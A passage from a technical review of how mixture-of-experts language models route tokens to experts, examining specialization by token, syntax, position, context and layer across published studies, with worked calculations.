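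In the encoder, the researchers found experts for punctuation, for conjunctions and articles, for proper names ("Colin", "Ken", "Sam") and for numbers, written as digits or as words such as "seven". One expert received mostly verbs, such as "died", "fell", "identified" and "submitted". Another received words for colours and spatial position, such as "blue", "yellow", "upper" and "inner", which is a grouping by meaning. Every layer also had at least one expert for the special markers that stand for the missing passages. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these cases from many experts with no clear specialty.

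They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. As a check, they calculated how widely the router spread the markers, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of markers that go to expert i. An even spread over 32 experts gives ln 32, or about 3.5. In the encoder the entropy was 2.2 in the first of the six layers and 1.2 in the last, which is equivalent to an even spread over about nine and three experts, respectively (e^2.2 and e^1.2). In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to about 30 experts. These figures cover only the markers, so the broader claim about the decoder depends on inspection by hand.

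The training task probably explains the difference. The decoder writes a marker before each missing passage, so markers make up a large part of its text. In the paper's example, they are two of the five tokens. Load balancing pushes each expert towards 1/32 of the tokens, or about 3%, so a single expert can't take all the markers. According to the paper, the decoder also balances its load over smaller groups of tokens (456 against 2,048), which cover a narrower range of meanings.

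Other decoders can still specialize. Nearly all current language models consist only of a decoder and learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text, where such markers don't crowd out other tokens. OpenMoE is a decoder that largely copies *ST-MoE*'s routing design, and it has a strong tendency to send given tokens to particular experts.

#### Mixtral's syntax examples

Jiang and colleagues suggested that Mixtral's routing follows syntax, based on three text samples (Python code, mathematics and English) in which they coloured each token by its first-choice expert. "self" in Python and "Question" in English each often went through a single expert, even though both words consist of several tokens. The tokens for indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

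Routing by token identity explains these examples at least as well as routing by syntax. The word "self" is always the same string, and indentation is made of the same few whitespace tokens. An example that favoured syntax would need different words in the same grammatical role to be sent to the same expert, such as the names of two different functions where the code defines them.

#### A test across six models

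Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, measured routing systematically instead of relying on such examples. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) from the OntoNotes collection through six models. Every word in OntoNotes has a part-of-speech label, such as noun, verb or determiner (words such as "the" and "this"). Each token inherits its word's label, so "human" and "ities" in "humanities" both count as nouns.

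For each part of speech, the researchers ranked the experts in each layer by how many tokens of that part of speech they processed. The specialization score is the percentage of these tokens that goes to the top k experts, so even routing across N experts would give the chance level, k/N. They also trained a small neural network to guess a token's part of speech using only its route through all the layers.

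| Model | Active / total experts | Specialization score | Score if routing were even | Part of speech guessed from the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 / 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 / 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 / 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 6 / 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 / 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |

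In every model, including Mixtral, the scores are two to six times what even routing would give. This comparison somewhat overstates specialization, because experts that receive many tokens of every kind raise the scores for all parts of speech. The scores are also a poor guide to which model specializes most. DBRX has the highest score and Qwen1.5-MoE the lowest, but the order reverses when Antoine and colleagues measure how far each expert's mix of parts of speech differs from the mix in the whole collection, with an average of 0.21 for DBRX and 0.73 for Qwen1.5-MoE.

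The scores and the guesses don't separate grammar from token identity. Suppose a router sent each vocabulary item to a fixed, randomly chosen pair of its 16 experts. If commas made up 45% of all punctuation, the comma's two experts would each receive at least 45% of the punctuation tokens, compared with 12.5% under even routing. This would look like specialization in punctuation, even though the routing didn't depend on grammar. Adverbs would score much lower because they are spread over many more words.

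The actual results partly fit this pattern. Punctuation has the highest score in all six models, and adverbs have the lowest in five. But random assignment could hardly explain the 45% score for nouns in Phi-3.5-MoE, since there are thousands of different nouns. Routers must, to some extent, group words that are similar in grammar or meaning.

The guessing test has a similar weakness. Antoine and colleagues report that looking up each word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is better than guesses from any model's routes. They also split the data into training and test sets token by token, so the same words appeared in both. The network could have learned to recognize the word from its route and then given the word's usual part of speech. A stricter version would test the network only on words missing from its training data.

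#### Later tests

Later studies confirm that routing correlates with part of speech, but they only partly separate the causes. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) calculates a score S = 1 − H/log₂E for each part of speech, where E is the number of experts and H is the entropy, in bits, of the tokens' distribution over them. A score of 0 means the tokens are spread evenly, and 1 means a single expert receives them all. The paper's new router scores higher than a standard one on every part of speech the paper plots. The largest gains are for prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, determiners and pronouns, and the paper interprets them as closer alignment with syntax. But each of these classes contains a small number of very common words, so a router that only became more consistent about individual words would show the same pattern.

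Silvestre Lopez reports, in a self-published analysis of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE, that experts mainly divide tokens into content words, function words, punctuation and capitalized tokens. The capitalized category is based on spelling, so it can include both content and function words. The categories are also too broad to distinguish OLMoE's experts for family words from those for place names, since both are content words.

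Function words are the most common words in English, so a router that separated common words from rare ones would appear to separate function words from content words. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, ruled out word frequency as the explanation. They trained small models of about 80 million parameters, with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers, and checked where the router placed the 50 most frequent content words, such as "time" and "city". If frequency mattered most, these words should have been close to "the" and "of", but they were closer to rarer content words in all eight layers.

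Ternovtsii and Bilak then matched 15 function words with content words of similar frequency. The router still separated the two groups, but only partly. Their silhouette score, which is 0 for groups that overlap completely and 1 for groups that are fully separate, ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across layers. One expert, for example, processes "were" and "are" along with the much rarer "both" and "each". Ternovtsii and Bilak take this as evidence that routing depends on syntactic role, but "both" and "each" are determiners and the other two are verbs, so the expert fits "function words" better than any one part of speech.

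This comparison controls for frequency but not for token identity, since each word in it could still have its own fixed route. The decisive test would keep the word and change its grammatical role, as with "run" in the examples above. Neither Antoine and colleagues nor Ternovtsii and Bilak report such a test. Ternovtsii and Bilak do compare the routes of "bank" in two sentences, but it is a noun in both.

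The reverse test is to keep the grammatical role and change the word. The multilingual model in *ST-MoE* provides some evidence here. One of its encoder experts received prepositions and conjunctions from several languages, including "for" in English, "pour" in French and their counterparts in Chinese and Japanese. Another received "of", "this", "le" and "la", together with the Chinese and Japanese particles for possession. These are different tokens, so token identity can't explain why they share an expert. However, "for" and "pour" have the same meaning, so the grouping might follow meaning as well as grammar.

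The same model had no experts for particular languages, unlike OpenMoE. *ST-MoE* attributes this to load balancing. Each group of tokens usually came from two to four texts, so it covered only a few languages. An expert for French would have received far too many tokens from a French group and none from most others.

### Neighbouring tokens

Claims about position mix up two questions. One is whether adjacent tokens tend to go to the same experts. The other is whether some experts are used more at a particular place in the text, such as the beginning or the 500th token.

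Jiang and colleagues examined the first question in Mixtral. They counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, and how often the pair shared at least one of their two experts. The table gives the range over eight sources of text.

| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 14–15% | 45–50% |
| 15 | 24–28% | 62–67% |
| 31 (last) | 20–26% | 45–54% |
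| Random routing | 12.5% | 46% |

The chance level for the first choice is simply one in eight. For the other column, suppose that a token uses experts A and B, and that the next token's experts are random. Its first expert is neither A nor B with probability 6/8. Seven experts then remain, of which five are neither A nor B, so the second expert also avoids them with probability 5/7. The two tokens therefore have at least one expert in common with probability

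1 − (6/8)(5/7) = 1 − 30/56 ≈ 46%

Repetition is close to chance in the first layer, but in layer 15 the first-choice expert repeats about twice as often as it would by chance. Expert popularity alone can't account for Mixtral's results, although a popular expert is more likely to be chosen for both tokens. To produce a 27% repetition rate this way, one expert would have to be the first choice for nearly half of all tokens, with the other seven sharing the rest equally. Each of Mixtral's experts processes only about a quarter of tokens.

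In newer models, the overall popularity of each expert matters more. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) recorded routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 8,000 tokens each of prose, code, mathematics and medical text. When the router selected an expert for one token, it selected the same expert for the next token 44.4% of the time. This is seven times the 6.25% expected if the router used all experts equally, but only twice the paper's chance level of 22.3%, which is presumably higher because the model uses its experts unevenly.

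*Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) made a similar comparison across eight models, with a baseline that keeps how often each expert is chosen but treats tokens as independent. Adjacent tokens shared 35.1% of their experts on average, against 10.5% for the baseline. Tokens three places apart still shared 26.4%.

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that the set of active experts changed at nearly every token in both gpt-oss models and in Qwen3-Next, which activates 10 of 512 experts. This is compatible with the figures above, because a set of four experts changes even if only one of them is replaced.

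#### Why neighbours share experts

The simplest explanation is that neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) finds that the expert overlap between consecutive tokens is nearly twice the random level, and attributes this to their common context. Attention draws on almost the same earlier text for both tokens, so it may add similar information to both hidden states. Since the router applies a linear map to the hidden state, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, similar hidden states tend to get similar scores.

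This would also explain why Mixtral's first layer repeats experts on consecutive tokens at a rate close to chance. The hidden state there still mostly reflects the token itself, and neighbouring tokens are usually different words. *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) reports that the routers in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 4 and Kimi K2 also tend to repeat an expert on the next token in higher layers but not in the lowest ones.

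Neighbours can share experts even if position has no effect on routing at all. Suppose that half of all documents are code and half are prose, and that the router selects expert A for 40% of tokens in code and 10% in prose, at random and regardless of position. Averaged over documents, expert A receives 25% of the tokens at position 1, position 500 and every other position. But if a token goes to expert A, the document is probably code, and the next token will go to expert A with probability

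(½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.1²) / 0.25 = 34%

Repetition is well above 25%, even though no expert has a preferred position. In this example, the overlap would be just as high whether tokens were three or three hundred places apart. The decline from 35.1% to 26.4% over three places suggests that real routing also depends on something more local, such as the current phrase.

### Absolute position

Testing whether experts favour particular positions requires averaging over many texts at each position. Xue and colleagues did this for OpenMoE and found some preferences. Consecutive positions tended to have the same preferred experts, such as experts 10 and 19.

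Position can't influence OpenMoE's router directly, because the model uses rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention, instead of adding a position vector to each token's vector as some models do. These embeddings make the strength of attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Information about absolute position must therefore enter the hidden state through attention. This could happen because each token attends only to earlier tokens, so a token near the beginning combines information from fewer tokens than a later one does. Texts also often begin with titles, names and dates, so an expert for names could look like an expert for early positions.

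Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, argue that position plays a crucial role in routing. They trained a classifier about as complex as a router to predict a token's position in a 256-token sequence from the hidden states at OLMoE's first mixture-of-experts layer. It identified the correct half of the sequence 91.7% of the time and the correct quarter 75.9% of the time. But it identified the exact position only 3.6% of the time (chance is 0.4%), and it could not distinguish odd positions from even ones.

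The hidden state therefore contains a rough indication of how far into the text a token is, and a router could use it. The experiment doesn't show that OLMoE's router does, because the classifier learned its own weights to predict position. Bershatsky and Oseledets describe recoverable position only as a necessary condition for routing by position. Their other evidence is that the same expert is active on nearby tokens more often than it would be under random routing, but this could also result from similar hidden states. A direct test would place the same passage after varying amounts of unrelated text and check whether its routes change in the same way each time.

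Xue and colleagues found that the token affected routing in OpenMoE more than its position did. The standard deviation across experts was larger for vocabulary items than for positions, so knowing the token narrows down the expert much more than knowing its position.

Position has a more practical effect in models that limit how many tokens an expert may process. In OpenMoE, once an expert reaches its limit, the layer skips any further tokens sent to it. Tokens late in a sequence are more likely to arrive at a full expert, even if the router chooses experts for them exactly as it does for early ones. OpenMoE rarely skipped tokens in text like its training data, even after position 1,500, but it skipped a large share of the later tokens in multilingual text and chatbot instructions. Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE have no such limit, but when Xue and colleagues imposed one, both models also skipped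 tokens towards the end.

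## Does the same token take the same route in a different context?

A token usually keeps only some of its experts when the surrounding text changes, and it tends to keep fewer the more the two contexts differ. This happens because the router's input depends on the context as well as the token.

### How context reaches the router

The token "apple" enters a model as the same vector whether it appears in a recipe or a program, but attention adds information from the earlier text before the vector reaches the router.

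Suppose a hidden state is just two numbers, (a, b), and a layer has three experts, of which the router picks one. If the experts' rows in the router matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), their scores are a, b and −a − b. Let the vector for "apple" be (2, 1). The table shows how adding a context vector changes which expert the router picks.

| Context | Context vector | Hidden state | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen expert |
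|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 | A |
| Recipe | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −4 | A |
| Program | (−1.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 | B |
| Article about New York | (−3, −2) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | C |

The token still matters, because context changes the route only when its contribution outweighs the token's. On its own, "apple" scores one point higher for expert A than for expert B, and the program shifts the balance by 2.5 points towards B. If the token's vector were three times as long, (6, 3), expert A would lead by three points, and the same program would leave A ahead by 4.5 to 4.

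### Similar hidden states get similar scores

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues put a limit on how far the scores of two tokens can differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be the tokens' hidden states in one layer and W the router matrix. Their Proposition 1 is

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states in a sample of text, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector along those directions. So the distance between the scores is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the hidden states along the main directions, plus a remainder. The remainder is small when nearly all of the difference between hidden states lies along the main directions, as it did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite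 when Wang and colleagues kept 1,200 of them.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Split the difference x₁ − x₂ into its part along the main directions and the rest.
2. Apply W to both parts. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, which gives two terms.
3. Replace the first term by its largest possible value, the stretching factor times the length of that part.

Two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same router scores. But tokens with nearly the same scores can have very different hidden states, because some directions in the hidden state don't affect the scores. In OpenMoE-8B, for example, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the router matrix has 32 rows, so at least 2,016 independent directions have no effect on routing.

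Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layer of five models, using 16 sequences of web text. For every pair of tokens, they compared the distance between the hidden states with the distance between the scores. The pairs with similar hidden states all had similar scores. When the hidden states were further apart, the score distances ranged from small to large.

Wang and colleagues compared 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematics by their average hidden states and by how often they used each expert. Sequences with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs with one sequence from each collection had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. A simple explanation for experts' domain preferences is therefore that text from different domains produces different hidden states, which the router sends to different experts.

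The proposition holds for any matrix, trained or random, so the plots could not have exceeded the limit. The limit is also loose: in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in score are far below it. The triangle shows that similar hidden states are not necessary for explaining similar expert use, although the paper's abstract calls them both necessary and sufficient. The geometric account is useful because it turns a question about routing into one about hidden states. Whether "apple" keeps its route depends on how far and in which directions the context moves its hidden state, which only measurement can establish.

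Even if a token's scores barely change between contexts, its selected experts can change, because the top-k step has a sharp cut-off. The selection is certain to stay the same only if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the hidden states of 50,000 tokens. The highest-scoring expert mostly stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only be swaps in rank. Still, a study that counts all the selected experts will probably find more sensitivity to context than one that counts only the highest-scoring expert.

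### One word in two contexts

The most direct test is to put the same word in two contexts and compare the experts it is routed to. Wang and colleagues did this in gpt-oss-20b with "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context. In the first layer, the model routed the word to largely the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical text. They show both results as diagrams of the active experts but don't quantify the overlap.

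Ternovtsii and Bilak found that "bank" shared only 14% to 33% of its experts between a phrase about a muddy river bank and one about a central bank. They conclude that routing follows meaning, not position. But this is one pair of phrases in a small model that they built for the purpose, and the words just before "bank" also differ, which could affect the routing too.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) used a larger sample, tracing the first-choice expert for 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons had three functions: marking a type in Python code, introducing what follows, and separating hours from minutes. When the routes are plotted as lines through the layers, they form a visibly different bundle for each function. However, the plot doesn't separate the effect of the colon's function from the effect of neighbouring tokens.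 A colon in a time of day nearly always follows a digit, so information about the previous token alone could produce a separate bundle.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests context without relying on chosen examples, although they designed it to study how routers respond to unusual input. They reversed or shuffled the tokens in 16 sequences of web text, which changes every token's context but keeps the same set of tokens. The average of the highest routing weight fell. It would have stayed the same if the scores depended on the token alone, so the routers' scores must depend on the order of the text. Scrambled text is an extreme change of context, though, and the measure doesn't count how many tokens switched experts.

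### Words in the same sense and in different senses

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested word meaning on 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. The researchers asked the model to define the word as used in the sentence, and supplied the opening of its reasoning, a fixed phrase that ends with the word. The text immediately before the word was therefore always the same, and only the earlier sentence differed.

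For each layer, they counted the experts that both members of a pair used, and corrected the count for chance:

score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

A score of 0 means no more overlap than random selection would give, and 1 means all the selected experts are the same. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. If a pair shares five experts, its score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

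Pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses in DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B (p < 0.001 for each, averaged over layers). The difference was largest in the middle layers. A revised version of the study extends the test to six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families and adds a reverse test, which keeps the sentence and replaces the word with a similar or dissimilar one. The results again support routing by meaning, but the differences are at most about 0.06 on the corrected scale. That is less than half an expert out of eight for a model like DeepSeek-R1, and less than a tenth of an expert out of two for Mixtral 8x7B.

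A word's route therefore varies slightly but detectably with its sense, though the sense itself might not be the cause. Two sentences that use "bank" for a riverside are probably more alike in topic than a sentence about a river and one about a loan, which may explain part of the difference in routes. Asking the model for a definition may also have increased the difference, because the word's sense then matters for what the model writes next.

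Olson and colleagues found a larger difference in larger models and suggest that semantic routing emerges with scale. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 was also trained differently from Mixtral and has far more experts, either of which could explain the larger difference.

### Thousands of repeated tokens in one task

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured how much of a token's route stays the same when the context changes. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a single task, writing a C function that sorts a list of numbers, and branched its output wherever the next token was uncertain. This produced 851 complete programs. They then compared the experts used at matching positions in pairs of programs, both where the tokens were the same and where they differed.

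They also sorted the programs by whether they compile to identical machine instructions. Programs with identical instructions differ almost only in comments and blank lines. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of eight experts.

| Positions compared | First layer | Layer 20 of 40 | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, equivalent programs | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
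| Same token, different programs | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Different tokens, equivalent programs | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Different tokens, different programs | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Random selection | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Two sets of eight experts that share m experts have a similarity of m/(16 − m), so 0.65 corresponds to about six shared experts, 0.48 to about five, and 0.18 to between two and three. When the same token appears in two different programs, about five of its eight experts are therefore the same on average.

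The contexts in this comparison are very similar because every program answers the same request. Expert overlap fell as the contexts diverged. In 20 pairs of programs that split at a known point, matching tokens had a similarity of 0.58 just after the split and 0.29 after 200 more tokens, a drop from about six shared experts to between three and four.

In Hayashi and colleagues' data, context affects routing more in the middle layers than in the first, but even in the middle layers, positions with the same token share about twice as many experts as positions with different tokens. They conclude that the token dominates routing in the first layers and context dominates in the middle ones, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

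The overlap between different tokens is also weak evidence that the shared context affects routing, even though it is 11 times the random level. The random level assumes that the router uses all experts equally, but in layer 14 it selected one expert for 67% of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens would both use that expert 45% of the time (0.67²), so it alone would account for an average of 0.45 shared experts per pair, compared with 0.25 from all 256 experts under even routing.

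### What the model is about to write

A token's context can include the model's own reasoning so far. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, had models solve problems and compared the routes at fixed points in the output. At the marker that ends a Qwen model's reply, the routes from ten competition problems grouped by problem, and fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, the routes at the marker that opens the final answer grouped by reasoning effort (low, medium or high), with less than 1% mixing.

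These routes come from the step in which the model predicts the marker, when the router is still processing the token before it. That token can differ between problems because replies can end differently, so the Qwen result doesn't fully control for the token being read. The gpt-oss marker is a fixed sequence of three tokens, which provides better control after the first token. But higher reasoning effort usually means a longer text, so position could contribute to the separation.

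Chen and colleagues then compared routes at the marker that opens the answer, across 64 attempts at the same problem. Attempts with similar routes at this marker tended to give the same final answer, even though none of the answer had appeared yet. The link was stronger when they averaged the routes over 16 tokens, but those usually include part of the answer. So identical tokens can take different routes depending on what the model is about to write. The routes don't show whether the answer is right, because many attempts can make the same mistake.

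### Different routes or different neurons?

Restricting the comparison of domains to tokens that occur in every text sample, as in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, roughly doubled the overlap of important neurons between domains in OLMoE, from 23.7% to 48.2%. If the token explained everything, the overlap between domains should have risen to the level found between two samples from the same domain. That level rose too, from 74.3% to 85.7%, so a gap of 37 percentage points remained. The results for three of the six models were:

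| Model | Gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap, all tokens | Gap, shared tokens only | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 50.7 points | 37.4 points | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8 points | 42.9 points | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47.2 points | 42.7 points | 91% |

In all six models, at least 74% of the gap remains, which is strong evidence that context affects what the experts compute but weaker evidence about routing. Even if the router sent every comma to the same experts, the commas' hidden states would still differ between a medical text and a program, and could activate different neurons inside those experts. The few shared tokens are also probably punctuation marks and similar symbols, since they occur in Chinese, code and medical text. The role of such symbols may depend on context more than the role of a word like "Lebanon" does.

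### Did OpenMoE train for too little time?

These findings contradict Xue and colleagues' claim that OpenMoE's routing is independent of context. Wang and colleagues believe OpenMoE produced that result because it wasn't trained enough. This would fit the geometric account, because an undertrained model might add little useful context to its hidden states, so the token's own vector would determine the route.

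OpenMoE's test scores give this some support. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the model scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On WiC, the collection Olson and colleagues used, it scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. But TinyLLaMA, a small dense model trained on 3 trillion tokens, scored only 50.1% on WiC, so a low score there doesn't reliably indicate too little training. On general knowledge questions, OpenMoE did slightly better than OpenLLaMA-3B, a dense model trained on a similar amount of data.

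Two other findings count against the explanation. DeepSeekMoE's routing depends on the token in the same way, even though the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's routes for "ed" and "an" hardly changed between versions of the model saved 200 billion tokens apart. If longer training made routing depend on context, those routes should have begun to shift.

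Hayashi and colleagues suggest instead that the choice of layer may explain the difference, since OpenMoE's published charts cover only one layer. This explanation doesn't work well either, because that layer is in the second half of the network, where context should already have influenced the hidden state, and the other expert layers looked similar.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two sides measured routing. Xue and colleagues added up all occurrences of a token and asked whether a few experts received most of them. Wang and colleagues took one token in two contexts and asked whether its experts changed. Both can be true. Suppose a router sends a token to experts A and B in 70% of contexts and to other pairs in the remaining 30%. A chart of all occurrences would show two tall bars, which looks like routing by token, while a comparison of two well-chosen contexts would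 show completely different experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B might well produce such a chart, because a token keeps about five of its eight experts when it appears in a different program.

Too little training could still have made OpenMoE's routing less sensitive to context than that of newer models. Testing this would require running OpenMoE itself on the same words in different contexts, then repeating the test after training it for longer. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hayashi and colleagues did this.

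### Why similar content can use different experts

Routes respond to context, but they may not record what a text is about. Wang and colleagues tested this with 30 questions from a mathematics competition, HMMT February 2025, and solutions written by 60 language models. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the solutions in pairs by the Jaccard similarity of their most-used experts, those that account for 80% of the selections.

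Two solutions to the same question by different models shared about 60% of these experts, about the same as two solutions to different questions by one model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped much more. The pattern was the same in all layers.

Expert use therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which question it answered. This may be because language models differ in vocabulary, formatting and how they lay out their reasoning, all of which change the tokens and their contexts. All 30 questions are also from mathematics, so their solutions probably share a good deal of mathematical language. The experiment shows that routes don't identify a solution's mathematical content, but they may still distinguish mathematics from, say, law.

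A strong correlation between routes and some property of the text would not prove that the router responds to that property. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that cannot, then trained simple classifiers to predict the first-choice expert from each part. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time with the first part and still about 67% of the time with the second, because the two parts carry related information.

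In all six models that Ye and colleagues studied, information about token identity, language and position was mainly in the part that cannot affect routing, especially in the middle layers. This is partly expected because that part usually has many more dimensions. The result could also be consistent with the token's strong effect on routing in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. If a router responded to a word's meaning or function rather than its identity, occurrences of the same word would still share many experts because they usually have similar meanings and functions.

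#### Prompts and answers

Expert use on a prompt is also a poor guide to expert use in the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired requests:

- to explain two different concepts in the same style
- to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language
- to solve a competition problem in two different languages

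While the model processed the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. Once it began generating text, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Similarity on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

The words of a prompt may still allow a good prediction where the expert counts do not, because averaging over a prompt can hide the few words that matter most for the answer. For example, two prompts that differ only in the name of the language to use will have almost the same average expert use, since nearly all their tokens are the same, but their answers will differ in almost every token.

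This limits what studies can conclude from exam questions alone. A model may use the same experts to read a biology question and a chemistry question, but different ones when it works out the answers. Prompts can be especially uninformative in the deepest layers of gpt-oss-20b, where even unrelated ones activate nearly the same experts.

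## How does specialization change from the first layer to the last?

Each layer has its own experts, so an expert's number identifies it only within that layer. Even there, the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping experts 7 and 12, along with their rows in the router matrix, would not change the model's output.

It therefore makes no sense to ask whether an expert keeps its specialty from layer to layer. One can ask whether the same kind of sorting recurs, for example whether OLMoE's layer 8 has an expert for religious words, as layer 7 does. One can also ask whether tokens that share an expert in layer 7 tend to share one in layer 8.

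### Tokens that travel together

Muennighoff and colleagues measure how often two experts process the same tokens, which they call co-activation:

co-activation of A with B = (tokens for which the router selects both A and B) / (tokens for which it selects A)

When one OLMoE expert is active, any other given expert in the same layer has an 11% chance of being active too if routing is random, because the model activates seven of the other 63. For an expert in a different layer, the chance is 8 in 64, or 12.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues found few pairs within a layer that were often active together. One exception is experts 23 and 48 in layer 7, which reach 60% and both specialize in connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Then".

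Some co-activation between experts in different layers is almost inevitable. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, two tokens with similar hidden states in one layer will usually still be similar in the next and get similar router scores there. For example, when Ye, Yuan and Sharkey traced colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons with the same function followed similar routes through the layers. High co-activation between layers is therefore not enough to show that two experts work together on a task.

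Whether the same kind of sorting recurs depends on what one measures, and the published curves have quite different shapes.

| Measure | Study | Course from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly vocabulary items favour particular experts | Muennighoff and colleagues | Rises |
| How unusual the tokens are that an expert receives | Herbst and colleagues | One phase early, a stronger one in the middle |
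| How unusual the tokens are that an expert promotes | Herbst and colleagues | Rises sharply in late layers |
| How differently the router treats two languages | *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*; *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* | High, low, high |
| How differently it treats mathematics or medicine and general text | *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* | Low, higher, low |

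### From the token read to the token predicted

Muennighoff and colleagues found that, on average, OLMoE routes a given vocabulary item more consistently to particular experts in later layers. Routing in those layers also depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. They consider the second result intuitive because the prediction is still uncertain in early layers.

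The hidden state starts as the vector for the current token. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token. Its content must therefore shift from the current token to the next one as it passes through the layers. If the model reads "Merry", for example, a late layer might send the token to an expert for holidays, because the hidden state already points towards "Christmas".

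Some of this agreement between routes and predictions would arise even if sorting by the next word served no purpose. The final matrix works on nearly the same vector as the last router, with only the output of the last layer's experts added, so tokens with similar vectors at that point will get similar experts and similar predictions.

Sorting tokens by the next word also fits the finding that a token's route depends on its context. The next word depends on context too, so a router that sorts by the next word can send the same token to different experts in different sentences.

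### Broad and narrow groups of words

Herbst and colleagues measured this shift in OLMoE with their divergence score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as an expert's mix of tokens differs more from its layer's average. They ran a million tokens through the model and calculated one score for the tokens each expert receives and another for the tokens its output promotes.

The second score uses the logit lens, which multiplies an expert's output vector by the model's final matrix, as if no further layers followed, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most.

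The scores for received tokens show that the router sorts in two phases, beginning early in the network and sorting more intensively in the middle layers. The scores for promoted tokens instead rise sharply in the late layers. Herbst and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 as a strong bias towards a narrow set of tokens.

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where the final matrix cannot yet decode an expert's output, so Herbst and colleagues rely mainly on the scores for received tokens there. An early expert could have a narrow effect that the logit lens misses. Part of the late rise may therefore come from the logit lens becoming more reliable, though this is less of a concern for the rise from the middle layers to the last ones.

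#### From 10 groups to 5,000

Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary for this score by clustering the vectors in the final matrix, one for each vocabulary item, into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 groups. The groups range from broad topics such as biology, when there are few, to narrow themes such as bees and honey, when there are many.

To see what varying the number can reveal, suppose that 5,000 equally common small groups make up ten equally common broad ones, and that the layer as a whole promotes all of them equally.

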